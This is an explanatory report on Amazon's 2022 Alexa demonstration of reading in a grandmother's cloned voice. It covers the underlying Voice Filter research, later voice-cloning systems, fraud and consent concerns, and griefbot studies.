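# Amazon's 2022 demonstration of Alexa reading in a dead grandmother's voice

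## What Amazon showed in June 2022

On 22 June 2022, at a conference in Las Vegas, Amazon played a short video in which Alexa read to a boy from *The Wizard of Oz* in a synthetic copy of his grandmother's voice. Alexa is the voice assistant that answers spoken requests on Amazon's Echo speakers and many other devices. Rohit Prasad, the senior vice president and head scientist for Alexa, presented the video as a preview of a feature still in development, which would let Alexa imitate a person's voice after hearing less than a minute of their speech. Prasad introduced it with a remark about everyone who had lost someone during the COVID-19 pandemic, and within a day headlines were describing an Alexa that could talk like a dead relative.

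The scene is a child's bedroom. *Alexa has a new voice* (Paúl, 2022) describes a panda-faced children's Echo Dot on the bedside table. A boy asks, "Alexa, can Grandma finish reading me 'The Wizard of Oz'?" Alexa says "Okay!" in its usual voice, and then another voice reads a few sentences from the scene in which the Cowardly Lion asks for courage. *Amazon's plan for Alexa to mimic anyone's voice raises fears* (Mellor, 2022) describes this second voice as humanlike, soft and kind. According to The Daily Wire's *Amazon Showcases Technology Transforming Alexa's Voice Into Your Deceased Loved Ones' Voice*, the excerpt includes the Wizard's answer that the Lion needs only confidence in himself. Prasad then told the audience, "Instead of Alexa's voice reading the book, it's the kid's grandma's voice."

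Prasad's remarks just before the clip led the audience to conclude that the boy's grandmother had died. The boy's request doesn't indicate this, since a child could say the same words about a grandmother who lives in another city.

### The conference and the speaker

Amazon first held re:MARS, whose name stands for machine learning, automation, robotics and space, in 2019. Amazon (2022) billed the conference as a meeting of "luminaries and technical experts" in those fields. The video was part of the keynote on the second day of the 2022 conference. Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud computing arm, has posted the recording with a running order. Amazon's chief technologist for robotics talked about warehouse machines, and its vice president for physical retail talked about shops without checkouts. Prasad followed with just under 22 minutes on Alexa, and after him came guests working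 on space habitats, brain-computer interfaces and lunar exploration. Silicon UK's *Amazon Reveals Alexa Option To Mimic Any Person's Voice* places the demonstration about one hour and two minutes into the recording, which is in the last few minutes of Prasad's slot.

Prasad had worked on speech for his whole career. According to the notes to a 2021 podcast interview, *Rohit Prasad Amazon VP and Head Scientist for Alexa AI*, he researched speech compression for wireless use in graduate school and spent nearly 14 years at the defense contractor Raytheon BBN, mostly on government-funded speech projects. He joined the Alexa team in 2013, before the product went on sale. He later traced the ambition behind Alexa to the talking computer in *Star Trek* in a profile by Amazon.

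### How Alexa got its earlier voices

Machines read aloud using text-to-speech, software that turns written text into spoken audio. The technology changed a good deal between Alexa's launch and the grandmother video, and Fast Company Middle East's *Why Amazon's "dead grandma" Alexa is just the beginning for voice cloning* describes how.

The first Alexa came out with the Echo speaker in November 2014. It relied on technology from Ivona, a Polish company that Amazon had bought the year before. Its voice probably belonged to Nina Rolle, a voice artist from Boulder, though neither Rolle nor Amazon ever confirmed this. Early versions used a "concatenative" method. Engineers record one speaker for many hours and cut the recordings into fragments, which the software joins to form the words in a text. This preserves the speaker's timbre (the quality that distinguishes one voice from another at the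 same pitch and loudness) because every fragment is a recording of that speaker. But the voice is hard to modify, and creating a new one requires more studio recordings.

An alternative, parametric text-to-speech, does not use the library. It assembles statistical models of individual speech sounds into a sequence and passes the result through a synthesizer called a vocoder. This gives developers control over the output, but the speech sounds muffled and robotic.

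By 2022 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other large developers had all adopted some form of neural text-to-speech, in which a neural network trained on recordings of people talking models the sound wave from scratch. The network learns both pronunciation and prosody, which is the rhythm, stress, pauses and melody of speech. It can also switch between speakers' voices fairly easily. This made voice cloning, which uses recordings of a particular person to make a synthetic voice that sounds like them, far more practical.

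Amazon already sold Alexa voices modeled on Samuel L. Jackson, Melissa McCarthy and Shaquille O'Neal. Each voice had taken about 60 hours of studio recording, yet it could only give the weather, tell jokes and stories, and respond to certain questions. Alexa used its standard voice for everything else.

Prasad made one technical claim on stage, that Amazon could now produce a high-quality voice from less than a minute of recording, where it had once needed hours in a studio. A minute is 1/3,600 of 60 hours, but the comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the celebrity voices were finished products that had to work for real customers, while the grandmother's voice only had to read a few sentences of one book. Prasad explained in one sentence that Amazon had treated the problem as voice conversion, which makes existing speech sound like another speaker without changing the words.

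The public had already encountered cloned voices. Podcast editors were using them to correct misspoken lines. *Alexa Deepfakes Deceased Grandmother's Voice to Read to a Child*, a report on the demonstration by the trade site Voicebot, recalled that Amazon had built a Colonel Sanders voice for the fried-chicken chain KFC. The Japanese toy maker Takara Tomy had a children's speaker, the Coemo, that told stories in a parent's voice after the parent read a script for about 15 minutes. Film-makers had also cloned the voices of the dead. A 2021 documentary used a synthetic voice for Anthony Bourdain, the chef who died in 2018, and a Netflix series did the same for Andy Warhol. Amazon's proposal differed in that the voice would belong to a private person, a short recording would be enough to copy it, and the copy would speak from a device that millions of households already owned.

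### Companionship, empathy and trust

Most of Prasad's talk was about "ambient intelligence". In *Alexa's head scientist on conversational exploration, ambient AI* (2022), an interview Amazon Science published the same day, he defined this as AI embedded everywhere in a person's surroundings. Such a system uses sound, vision, ultrasound and other sensors to respond to requests and anticipate needs. For example, if a garage door that is normally shut at 9 p.m. is open, Alexa can point it out unasked. Prasad said Alexa already initiated more than 30% of its smart-home interactions.

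Prasad then turned to "generalizable intelligence", by which he meant systems that can accomplish multiple tasks, adapt quickly as their environment changes, and learn new concepts and actions with minimal human input, rather than an all-knowing machine. Alexa then consisted of more than 30 machine learning systems, and according to VentureBeat it handled over a billion requests a week in 17 languages. Prasad argued that customers wanted still more from Alexa, so it could not remain a collection of special-purpose modules and had to learn for itself and apply what it learned to new situations. He argued that a household assistant was the most practical place to develop that ability because it handles many kinds of tasks at once.

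Prasad presented the demonstration as an example of Alexa as a companion. He liked to describe Alexa as an assistant, an advisor and a companion, and had used the same three terms in an interview with Fortune (2022) three months earlier. The words on the screen behind him at that point in the talk were "Human-like empathy". He could fairly have used the demonstration as an example of learning with little human input instead, since the system learned the voice from under a minute of audio.

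Prasad said the most surprising thing to him about Alexa was "the companionship relationship we have with it". In such a relationship, he said, "human attributes of empathy and affect are key for building trust" (affect here means the expression of feeling). He added that these attributes mattered even more during the pandemic, "when so many of us have lost someone we love". AI could not take away the pain of that loss, he said, but "it can definitely make their memories last". The video then played. GeekWire, reporting from Las Vegas, adds that Prasad called the voice feature one of several new capabilities in progress and said that it "enables lasting personal relationships".

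The opening observation is plausible, though the published accounts of the talk give no figures for it. According to Amazon's later profile of Prasad, children and older customers in particular treat Alexa as a companion and have longer conversations with it. The step from empathy to the grandmother's voice is weaker. Empathy ordinarily means noticing what another person feels and responding to it. In the video, the software reads a printed text on request, and the warmth a viewer hears comes from the sound of the voice. The argument also shifts from the trust people place in Alexa, which CTV News reported the feature was meant to increase, to a family's attachment to someone they had lost. A familiar voice might well lead a child to trust the device, but that is a different benefit from remembering a grandmother.

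An ordinary recording already makes memories last, and the method needs a recording to start from. The copied voice can also say things the person never recorded. In the video, the boy hears a chapter of a book that his grandmother, as far as the story goes, never finished reading to him.

Reporters quoted the key sentence differently. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon demos Alexa reading 'The Wizard of Oz'* (2022), Mellor and Silicon UK have Prasad promising to make "the memories" last. GeekWire, VentureBeat, CTV News and Michigan Public (2022) all have "their memories", and Paúl printed "[loved ones'] memories", a substitution that makes sense if the original word was "their". "Their" is more likely, and it ties the promise more closely to the people who have died. In the technical sentence, some reports say Amazon had avoided treating the problem as a speech-generation "task" and others say "path",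 but the meaning is the same.

Amazon gave the demonstration little attention in its own coverage. In its live blog of the conference, Amazon (2022) summarized Prasad's talk with the idea that Alexa could remind people about an open back door and could "also just be a friend", and left out the grandmother. The company also left her out of the list of highlights it published the following week. When Amazon Science asked Prasad which part of the keynote excited him most, he chose "conversational explorations", a way of researching a topic by talking to Alexa. The company may not have expected a clip near the end of a 22-minute talk to become the news.

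### What the video left open

The audience never heard the real grandmother, so they couldn't tell how closely the imitation matched her voice. Fast Company Middle East conceded that it sounded "grandmother-y enough", which is about as much as a stranger could judge. The clip did show that Amazon could produce a pleasant, natural-sounding voice quite unlike Alexa's standard one.

The demonstration was a prepared video. Prasad did not make a request to a working device on stage or have Alexa copy an audience member's voice. The clip doesn't show how long the voice took to build, how many attempts Amazon made, or whether the device generated the reading on the spot. It also doesn't show the recording used to create the voice, so the figure of less than a minute rests on Prasad's word and Amazon's published research. The boy's request to "finish" the reading implies that Alexa knew where to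 resume, but the clip doesn't explain how. Voicebot's reporter supposed that Alexa had bookmarked the place where the reading had stopped.

Prasad gave the feature no name or release date, saying only that Amazon was "working on" it, and he described no safeguards. Ars Technica reported, in an article Zeus News carried, that Amazon had not explained how permission would work, especially for someone who has died. The video begins after someone has found a recording of the grandmother, given it to Amazon and set up the voice on a child's speaker.

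No report of the event establishes that the grandmother was a real person, names her or the boy, or identifies the recording that the voice came from. SiliconANGLE called her "recently deceased" without giving a source, and other outlets stated her death as fact, apparently relying on Prasad's introduction. Prasad soon played down the connection with the dead in an interview quoted in Bloomberg's *Amazon's Alexa Impersonates Grandma, Creeping Out the Internet* (2022). The voice may have belonged to the boy's own grandmother, living or dead, or equally to a voice actor or a speaker from one of Amazon's research datasets, with the boy playing a part.

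## How a voice was copied from one minute of speech

The grandmother's voice most likely came from a method that Amazon's speech researchers had published four months earlier, in February 2022. *Voice Filter* (Gabryś, Huybrechts and colleagues, 2022) shows how to build a synthetic voice from one minute of a person's recorded speech. An existing text-to-speech system first reads the text in its own voice. A second program, the filter, then changes that voice into the person's.

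Prasad did not name the method on stage, so the link between the demonstration and this paper rests on other evidence. Fast Company Middle East reported that scientists at Amazon's text-to-speech lab in Gdansk, Poland, had developed the technology behind the demonstration, and then described the paper. The magazine had also corresponded with Alexa researchers about how the filter works. Prasad's remark about voice conversion also supports the link. According to GeekWire's *Amazon previews Alexa capability that synthesizes a person’s voice*, he spoke of "framing the problem as a voice-conversion task". The paper's abstract has "framing the few-shot TTS problem as a VC task", where TTS is text-to-speech, VC is voice conversion, and "few-shot" means learning from very few examples. Silicon UK and Information Age's *Amazon is teaching Alexa to deepfake your grandma* (2022) both mention a "personal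 voice filter" in their accounts of the demonstration, but print "conversation" where Prasad said "conversion".

Amazon may not have used exactly the published version. The team had four months to change it, and Prasad's figure of less than a minute is slightly lower than the paper's.

### Why conversion needs so little speech

*ConVoice* (2020), a paper on an earlier voice-conversion system, lists four main factors that define human speech: timbre, content, pitch and rhythm. A conventional text-to-speech model must learn to produce all four from text, and it needs several hours of studio recordings to do so well. A minute of speech contains perhaps 150 words and lacks many of the sound combinations found in a chapter of a children's book.

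Researchers already had ways to copy a voice from limited recordings. Some took a model trained on many speakers and adjusted it to the new person's samples. According to Gabryś and colleagues, one network handles both the words and the speaker's identity in this method, and it isn't clear which of its parameters control the voice. Adjusting such a network on a minute of speech can make it fit those few sentences too closely and read other text less clearly. Other researchers converted recordings of other people into the new voice and added them to the training data, but this still required at least 15 minutes of the person's own speech.

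Voice Filter uses a system already trained on hours of someone else's speech to produce the words, pronunciation and timing. The one minute of speech is needed only to capture how the person's voice differs from that system's.

### How Amazon trained the filter

The filter takes in a spectrogram of one voice and puts out a spectrogram of the same length in another voice. A spectrogram is a chart of sound that divides a recording into very short slices of time, called frames, and shows how much energy each frame has at different frequencies. Amazon's spectrograms used 80 frequency bands.

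Gabryś and colleagues trained the network on pairs of recordings with the same sentences in two voices, making one recording in each pair synthetically. This avoided two problems with the obvious approach of recording two people. Such pairs are expensive to collect, and because people speak at different speeds, engineers have to stretch or squeeze one recording to line it up with the other.

Amazon's researchers trained a text-to-speech model on 10 hours of speech from one man, a US English speaker reading in a neutral style. The model lets the user set how long each speech sound lasts. The researchers also had 80 hours of recordings from 120 other US English speakers, about 40 minutes from each. Alignment software marked where every sound in those recordings began and ended, and the model then spoke the same sentences with the same timing. If a woman in the recordings held the vowel in "road"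 for a fifth of a second, the synthetic voice did too. Every frame of the synthetic speech therefore lined up with a frame of real speech that had the same sound in a different voice.

According to a summary by Amazon Science, the key to the approach is that the filter's training examples come from the same text-to-speech model whose output it will later convert. The filter therefore has to handle only one input voice, which is much easier than converting any voice into any other.

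To produce a particular person's voice, the filter also receives a speaker embedding, a list of 256 numbers that summarizes how that voice sounds. A separate network, of the kind that checks whether two recordings come from the same speaker, calculates the embedding. The filter also receives the pitch contour, which tracks how the pitch rises and falls through the sentence. The filter is a fairly simple network with six convolutional layers, each combining information from five neighboring frames, then a recurrent layer that carries information forward from earlier frames, and a final dense layer. The embedding and the pitch contour enter at the third convolutional layer.

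In the first of two training stages, the filter was trained to convert the synthetic man's speech into all 120 voices. At each step the training program measured the absolute difference between the filter's spectrogram and the real one, and adjusted the filter to reduce it. After 1 million steps the filter could produce any of the 120 voices, but it was unreliable on new ones.

In the second stage, the researchers tuned all of the filter's parameters for another 1,000 steps on one minute of the target speaker's speech. This presumably required the same kind of pairs, with the synthetic male voice repeating the speaker's sentences in the speaker's own timing. The researchers averaged the speaker embeddings from that minute and kept the average fixed, because letting the embedding vary between utterances made the results less stable. They regarded the tuned filter as specific to one person,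 so each new voice would need its own filter.

### One sentence through the system

Suppose the grandmother's voice has to read the Wizard's line to the Lion, "All you need is confidence in yourself." The text-to-speech model turns the text into speech sounds, predicts how long each should last, and produces a spectrogram of the generic voice saying the sentence. In the published system, that voice is a man's. The spectrogram already determines the pauses and emphasis.

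The system then estimates the pitch of the generic speech and adjusts it to suit the grandmother. Pitch here is the fundamental frequency, the rate at which the vocal cords vibrate, in hertz (Hz). Gabryś and colleagues describe the step as renormalizing the pitch to the target speaker's mean and variance, and they print no formula. The standard calculation would be:

new pitch = target mean + target deviation × (source pitch − source mean) ÷ source deviation

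The deviation is the standard deviation, which measures how far the pitch typically is from its mean. In an invented example, the man's pitch has a mean of 120 Hz and a deviation of 20 Hz, and the grandmother's has a mean of 190 Hz and a deviation of 30 Hz. When the man's voice rises to 140 Hz, it is one deviation above his mean, so the new pitch is one deviation above hers, 190 + 30 = 220 Hz. When his voice drops to 110 Hz, half a deviation below his mean, the new pitch is 175 Hz. The filter receives pitch as a logarithm, so the real system may do this calculation on a logarithmic scale, with somewhat different results.

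The new voice is higher and its pitch moves over a wider range. The difference between those two moments has grown from 30 Hz to 45 Hz, but the pitch still rises and falls exactly where it did in the man's voice.

Next, the filter converts the man's spectrogram using the adjusted pitch and what it learned from the minute of the grandmother's speech. This step changes the timbre. Finally, a vocoder, here a neural network, turns the converted spectrogram into audio that an Echo can play.

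### How close the copies came

Gabryś and colleagues tested the method on four men and four women, with 50 utterances for each. For every utterance, 25 listeners recruited online compared several versions side by side and scored them from 0 to 100. One version was an unlabeled real recording of the speaker. The similarity tests also included a deliberately poor match. The researchers compared their method with two others that used the same minute of speech: CopyCat, an earlier Amazon voice-conversion model, and a text-to-speech model trained on many speakers.

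| Version | Speaker similarity | Style similarity | Naturalness | Signal quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recording | 79.43 | 75.53 | 78.72 | 76.67 |
| Voice Filter | 67.96 | 64.40 | 53.09 | 56.28 |
| CopyCat | 66.57 | 63.56 | 52.08 | 55.28 |
| Multi-speaker text-to-speech | 65.83 | 62.10 | 50.71 | 54.24 |
| Deliberately poor match | 37.90 | 37.96 | not used | not used |

The poor match used to judge speaker similarity was speech converted into the least similar voice of the same sex. Voice Filter closed about 72% of the gap in similarity between that voice and the real recording. Its lead over the other two methods was statistically significant but small, at about 1 to 2.5 points on every score. The copies scored about 11 points below the real recordings on similarity and more than 25 points below them on naturalness.

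More recordings of the target speaker made no difference that listeners could detect. With 1, 5 and 25 minutes of speech, the similarity scores were 51.90, 51.93 and 52.00, and naturalness stayed at about 55. However, an automatic measure of signal quality improved steadily with more speech.

The same one-minute system scored 16 points lower for similarity in the second test than in the first. Such scores are meaningful only relative to others from the same test. One possible reason for the drop is that the first test included an obviously wrong voice, which would make the copies seem closer, while the second test's results list no such voice.

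The researchers also compared Voice Filter with an Amazon system that had 30 minutes of the target's speech. Listeners rated the 30-minute system higher for speaker similarity, at 73.67 against 70.38. The two systems did not differ significantly in naturalness (55.21 for the 30-minute system and 55.24 for Voice Filter), signal quality or style similarity. Voice Filter scored higher on speaker similarity in an automatic comparison of speaker embeddings, but the listeners' ratings are the better guide here because the copy is meant to sound right to a person.

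### What the copy left out

The copy would not reproduce the way the grandmother read. The Alexa researchers explained in an email to Fast Company Middle East that the filter changes only the timbre and that the prosody comes from the generic voice. The magazine wrote that the result would sound like her but would not stretch the words she liked to stretch or leave her long pauses between others. However, the pitch adjustment does give the copy her average pitch and range. Gabryś and colleagues did not adjust speaking rate or the length of individual sounds because these are hard to estimate from so little speech, and adjusting them caused serious flaws in the audio.

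Information Age reported the opposite, that the engineers had analyzed the prosody of the target voice and fed it to the filter. The paper and the email are better evidence because both come from the researchers.

Listeners in the style similarity test evidently did not judge style separately from the sound of the voice. The generic voice without the filter, which served as the poor match, scored 37.96 and the filtered version scored 64.40, though both had the same pauses and pattern of emphasis. Changing the timbre and overall pitch was enough to raise the score by 26 points, so the higher score does not show that any of the speaker's manner survived.

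Copying an expressive delivery took far more recording at the time. *Alexa's text-to-speech research at Interspeech 2022* (Bonafonte, 2022) describes another method from the same Amazon group that keeps a speaker's expressive style, but needs an hour of expressive speech from that person and 8 to 10 hours of neutral speech from someone else.

Few families have an hour of a grandmother reading with feeling. They are more likely to have a voicemail or a birthday video. In Amazon's tests, Gabryś and colleagues varied the amount of speech but not its quality, so the effect of a distant microphone, a noisy room or a worn tape is unknown.

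Their listeners were also online workers who did not know the speakers and had only a reference clip to compare with. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, a more recent study, points out that people have detailed and robust memories of voices they know personally, so a clone that fools strangers may not convince someone who knew the speaker well, such as a grandson.

### Cloning from a few seconds

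Systems from 2025 and 2026 need much less than a minute. In *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba that clones a voice from three seconds of speech. They trained it on more than 5 million hours of recordings, over 50,000 times the roughly 90 hours used for Voice Filter. Training on so many different voices lets a model imitate a new one from the clip alone, without any tuning.

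One common way to clone a voice from a short clip goes back to VALL-E, a 2023 Microsoft system. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) explains that the user supplies the clip, its transcript and some new text, and the model generates the new speech as a continuation of the clip. This carries over prosody and style as well as timbre. Hu and colleagues also found that cloning from a clip and its transcript preserves prosody better than cloning from a speaker embedding. Prosody, the main thing missing from the 2022 method, can therefore now be partly copied from a much shorter recording.

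But a few seconds of speech capture only how the person spoke at that moment. *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) says that a clip with little intonation can produce flat speech even when the text calls for strong emotion. For example, a grandmother's voicemail about a dentist appointment might reveal little about how she would have read the Cowardly Lion.

Longer recordings still help, up to a point. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) tested a Turkish system that accepts clips of 3 to 30 seconds. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, its clones scored 0.56 with 5 seconds of speech and between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. With a 60-second clip, nearly half the characters in a transcript of the cloned speech were wrong. A minute or more is useful if the system is tuned on it, as Amazon's was in 2022. In a test with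 four speakers, tuning took about two minutes of computing and raised similarity from 0.65 to 0.77.

Systems of this kind tend to copy the acoustic surroundings along with the voice, so a noisy clip gives worse speech, according to *Improving Noise Robustness of LLM-based Zero-shot TTS via Discrete Acoustic Token Denoising* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2025). In the tests by Saygili and colleagues, moderately loud background noise made the model skip 29% to 49% of the words.

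Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026), in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, measured a related trade-off in a voice-cloning model small enough to run on a phone. The model can work from the clip, which carries the speaker's rhythm and intonation but also the recording conditions, or from a speaker embedding, which reduces the voice to 192 numbers. On clips from everyday settings, voice similarity was 77.3 out of 100 with the embedding and 58.1 with the clip. Working directly from an old home video could keep more of the grandmother's way of speaking, but may reproduce her voice less accurately.

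Strangers, at least, now often mistake a voice clone for the real speaker. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* reports an experiment in which the typical participant judged a clone and a recording of the real speaker to be the same person 83.3% of the time, compared with 100% for two real recordings of one speaker and 11.1% for two different people with similar voices.

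Amazon has also moved on to models that clone voices from short audio files. Amazon Science's *Improving quality and robustness in LLM-based text-to-speech systems* lists the remaining difficulties as accents that carry over from one language into another, limited expressiveness, and a tendency to repeat words or stop mid-sentence. The last matters most for reading a book aloud. Amazon's researchers report cutting serious errors in long texts to less than one second per hour of speech, partly by having the model determine the sounds and their durations before it generates speech.

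## The criticism and Amazon's answers

Bloomberg collected reactions from social media the next day, including "creepy," "morbid" and "monstrosity." The demonstration reminded many people of the dystopian television series *Black Mirror*. Quaglia, in *Amazon's new invention could let you “speak” to the dead*, recalls the episode "Be Right Back," in which a woman pays a company for an AI replica of her dead boyfriend, grows frustrated by its small differences from him, and eventually locks it in the attic. Prasad had invited the comparison by telling the audience that "our dreams and science fiction are becoming a reality."

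Some of this unease may have come from unfamiliarity, though several of the objections don't depend on the idea being strange. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, called the idea "still strange to us right now" in Michigan Public's *Amazon's Alexa could soon speak in a dead relative's voice*, and said that the sooner people got used to it, the better.

### Impersonation

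The most practical worry was fraud. Mellor quoted a Twitter user who asked how soon criminals would use the feature to call people's families and beg for cash or ask for bank details. Maura Grossman, who studies the ethics of AI at the University of Waterloo, raised the same danger with Quaglia. Bloomberg pointed to false quotation, where someone uses a genuine recording of a person to produce a statement that person never made.

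Critics contrasted Amazon with Microsoft. On 21 June, the day before the demonstration, Microsoft announced limits on facial recognition and on its voice-cloning tool, Custom Neural Voice, as Arab News' *Microsoft restricts access to its AI facial recognition technology* (2022) reported. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, told Reuters that the company feared political deepfakes. Microsoft said in a statement that it restricted which customers could use the tool, defined acceptable uses, and added technical checks to help ensure that the speaker took part in making the voice.

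The timing made the contrast between the companies look sharper than it was. Microsoft said it had already adopted the voice controls, and WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Debuts Custom Neural Voice for Azure Cognitive Services* (2021) had reported 16 months earlier that developers needed the company's approval. Microsoft's rules also covered a product on sale, while Amazon was previewing one in development. Still, Microsoft could say how it would keep people from copying a voice without permission, which Prasad had not done.

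In Amazon's defense, cloning a voice from a minute of audio was not new. The Chinese company Baidu had demonstrated it in 2018, according to Popular Science's *Do we want Alexa mimicking anyone's voice?* Amazon's demonstration showed a voice playing from a speaker in a child's bedroom, and nothing in it suggested that users could save the audio or send it over a phone line. A determined fraudster would probably have gained little from Alexa. The feature's larger effect would have been to make voice copying an ordinary household activity.

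Kambhampati hoped the demonstration would make the public more vigilant, calling it "a good reminder that we can't trust our own ears."

More recent research supports his point about human listeners. For *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played pairs of clips to 1,290 listeners and asked whether both came from the same person. The speakers were 100 public figures, though listeners failed to recognize the speaker in 78% of the judgments. Listeners answered "same" for 69% of pairs of genuine recordings of one person made on different occasions, 59% of pairs of a genuine recording and a clone, and 26% of pairs of two different people of similar age and accent. Clones fooled people more often in the experiment described earlier, but listeners there also accepted real recordings more often. In both experiments, listeners accepted a clone about 85% as often as a real recording.

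Knowing that voice clones exist can persuade people to hang up and call the relative back, which works however good the clone is. It doesn't enable anyone to tell a cloned voice from a real one by ear.

Official figures show that criminals use cloned voices, but not how often. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.877 billion that people and businesses reported losing to internet crime in 2025. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a cloned voice imitates a loved one in trouble. The Twitter user had predicted this crime, which accounts for about one dollar in every 4,000 reported lost. Criminals also use cloned voices in fraudulent requests for company payments, where AI-related losses were $30 million, and in investment scams, where they were $632 million.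 The FBI doesn't separate losses involving cloned voices from those involving the chatbots and fake videos used in the same schemes.

The real total for distress calls is probably higher, since a victim fooled by a cloned voice has no particular reason to report that it was cloned. The FBI suggests, on weaker grounds, that many victims of investment fraud also don't realize how far AI was involved. It points to the gap between AI-related losses and the total of more than $8 billion, but plenty of investment scams need no AI.

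The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, gives a much larger figure of $3.5 billion in reported losses to imposter scams in 2025. That total covers all kinds of imposters and all means of contact. As of March 2025, the agency had no specific data on voice cloning, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025).

The evidence is better on how easily someone can clone a voice without permission. The same month, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six products lacked basic protections. The testers used existing audio of an employee. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked the testers only to confirm, by ticking a box or making a similar statement, that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript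 required a spoken consent statement, which Consumer Reports considered easy to get around.

Developers in 2026 still describe the same gap. Saygili and colleagues require a live reading and a voice match before tuning their Turkish system on someone's speech. They write that for instant clones made from a short clip, the only safeguard against misuse is the user's own statement of consent.

Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* proposes a "voice consent gate," which would let software clone a voice only with the speaker's agreement. This would stop most of the abuses that worried Amazon's critics. Microsoft's check on the speaker's participation has the same purpose. But a dead grandmother can't pass such a check, so to offer her voice to her family, Amazon would have had to leave out the strongest available protection or rely on permission she had recorded while alive.

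### The consent of the dead

Kambhampati, who was otherwise fairly relaxed about the technology, asked whether it was acceptable to copy the dead without their consent. Irina Raicu, director of the Internet Ethics Program at Santa Clara University, was more concerned about the effect on the living. She told Popular Mechanics, in a comment reproduced in Santa Clara University's *Alexa can Speak in Your Dead Grandmother’s Voice* (2022), that if the practice became accepted, it "could have a chilling effect on human communications." Someone who feared that their words might end up in "a weird avatar" of themselves would "have to second-guess everything."

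Raicu offered this as a possibility, and it depends on the practice becoming common. It also applies more to chatbots trained on a person's messages than to Amazon's filter. Such a chatbot can repeat the person's opinions and secrets, so a cautious person might write fewer of them. Amazon's filter learned only how someone sounded, so being careful about what they said would not protect them, since even a minute of talk about the weather would be enough.

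Families already keep letters, photographs and home videos without asking the dead, and most people see nothing wrong with that. A cloned voice goes further because it produces a performance the person never gave. How much that matters surely depends on the performance. Many grandmothers would be glad to read *The Wizard of Oz* to a grandson, but far fewer would want to endorse a product or take sides in a dispute over the will. General permission to "use my voice" wouldn't distinguish between these uses, and a grandmother who died before 2022 had probably never considered the question.

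British law does little to protect the voice of a dead person who wasn't famous. *When AI steals your voice, UK law is silent* (2026), a note from the law firm CMS, describes British protection as a patchwork of copyright, data protection, trademarks and passing off (the rule against trading on someone else's reputation). In the case of a grandmother's voicemail, copyright protects the recording but not the sound of her voice, the Data Protection Act 2018 covers only the living, and trademarks and passing off concern names and reputations used in trade.

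In the United States, legal protection for a dead person's voice varies by state. California and New York give heirs some control over its commercial use, but only if the voice had commercial value. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects everyone's voice for at least ten years after death. It mainly targets people who make an unauthorized copy available to the public, which a family playing one at home would probably not be doing. The rights also pass to the heirs, so the relative who wants the clone may be the person entitled to approve it, even if the grandmother would have hated the idea.

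### Comfort, dependence and memory

Kambhampati thought the feature might help grieving people the way watching old videos does. Grossman told Quaglia about a friend who regularly visited a medium to speak with her dead husband. Grossman had feared fraud or psychological harm, but the visits helped the friend through her loss. Quaglia also interviewed Angela Sheldon, a 62-year-old from Virginia who still tries to talk to her dead mother every day. Sheldon said even hearing "Yes I understand" would probably make her happy.

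Others expected harm. Mike Butcher, an editor at the technology site TechCrunch, called the idea "a recipe for deep psychological damage," without giving evidence. Michael Inouye, a technology analyst quoted in Popular Science, saw a narrower risk that the voice wouldn't match what relatives remembered. That seems likely because Amazon's published method did not copy a speaker's prosody, the rhythm and intonation of speech. Angeliki Kerasidou, an ethicist at Oxford, objected that a person keeps growing while a bot stays "static." This is a good reason not to treat the copy as a replacement for the person, but it doesn't by itself make the copy objectionable, since photographs are static too.

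Some of the closest evidence comes from research on griefbots, chatbots that compose new replies in the manner of a dead person. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had used one for at least a month. Most said it brought them relief. One woman had felt guilty for thinking that death might be kinder to her suffering grandmother. Talking to the simulated grandmother made her feel forgiven, though she knew it wasn't real. Another woman called her griefbot a crutch. Many were wary of depending on the software, and a wrong answer could abruptly remind them that they were talking to a chatbot.

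The interviewees' memories changed as well. One woman said she would gradually forget her father's sternness because she didn't want him to be like that. Another showed her simulated grandmother an old photograph and got back a story about a windy day and a scarf. She couldn't tell whether she had forgotten the event or the software had made it up.

Li and Lan recruited people through social media platforms where users discuss digital mourning. They acknowledge that this may have attracted people who were open to the technology. Someone who tried a griefbot once and hated it would not have qualified. The interviews show that griefbots can comfort people and confuse their memories, but they don't show how often either happens or whether users grieve better in the long run.

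Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, named the memory problem "mnemonic distortion" in a paper published on 3 November 2026. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) sets out the argument that invented material about a dead person enters our memory of them, so that part of our idea of the person comes from the software. This happens because a griefbot delivers accurate, extrapolated and invented statements in the same style and apparently from the same speaker. Ward compares the griefbot to a biography with unmarked false passages. A reader who knows the subject recognizes the true parts and therefore trusts the rest.

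Ward concedes that people already reconstruct their memories and that these systems may be valuable memorials, but says the danger depends on how the systems are designed. A photograph is safer because it adds no new claims about the person.

By that standard, the grandmother's voice is closer to a photograph than to a griefbot. L. Frank Baum wrote the words, and the boy hears nothing false about his grandmother's life or opinions. He might later remember her reading a chapter she never read, in a style that wasn't hers, but that is a small distortion compared with an invented conversation. The voice also offers much less comfort than a griefbot, because it only reads from a printed book and can't forgive anyone or tell Angela Sheldon that it understands. Dependence is harder to rule out, since a child could ask for the voice every night.

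Alexa would be much more like a griefbot if it gave its ordinary answers in the copied voice. Popular Science understood Amazon to be planning this, and wrote that users would be able to replace the standard voice with anyone's. In the video, Alexa used the copied voice only to read.

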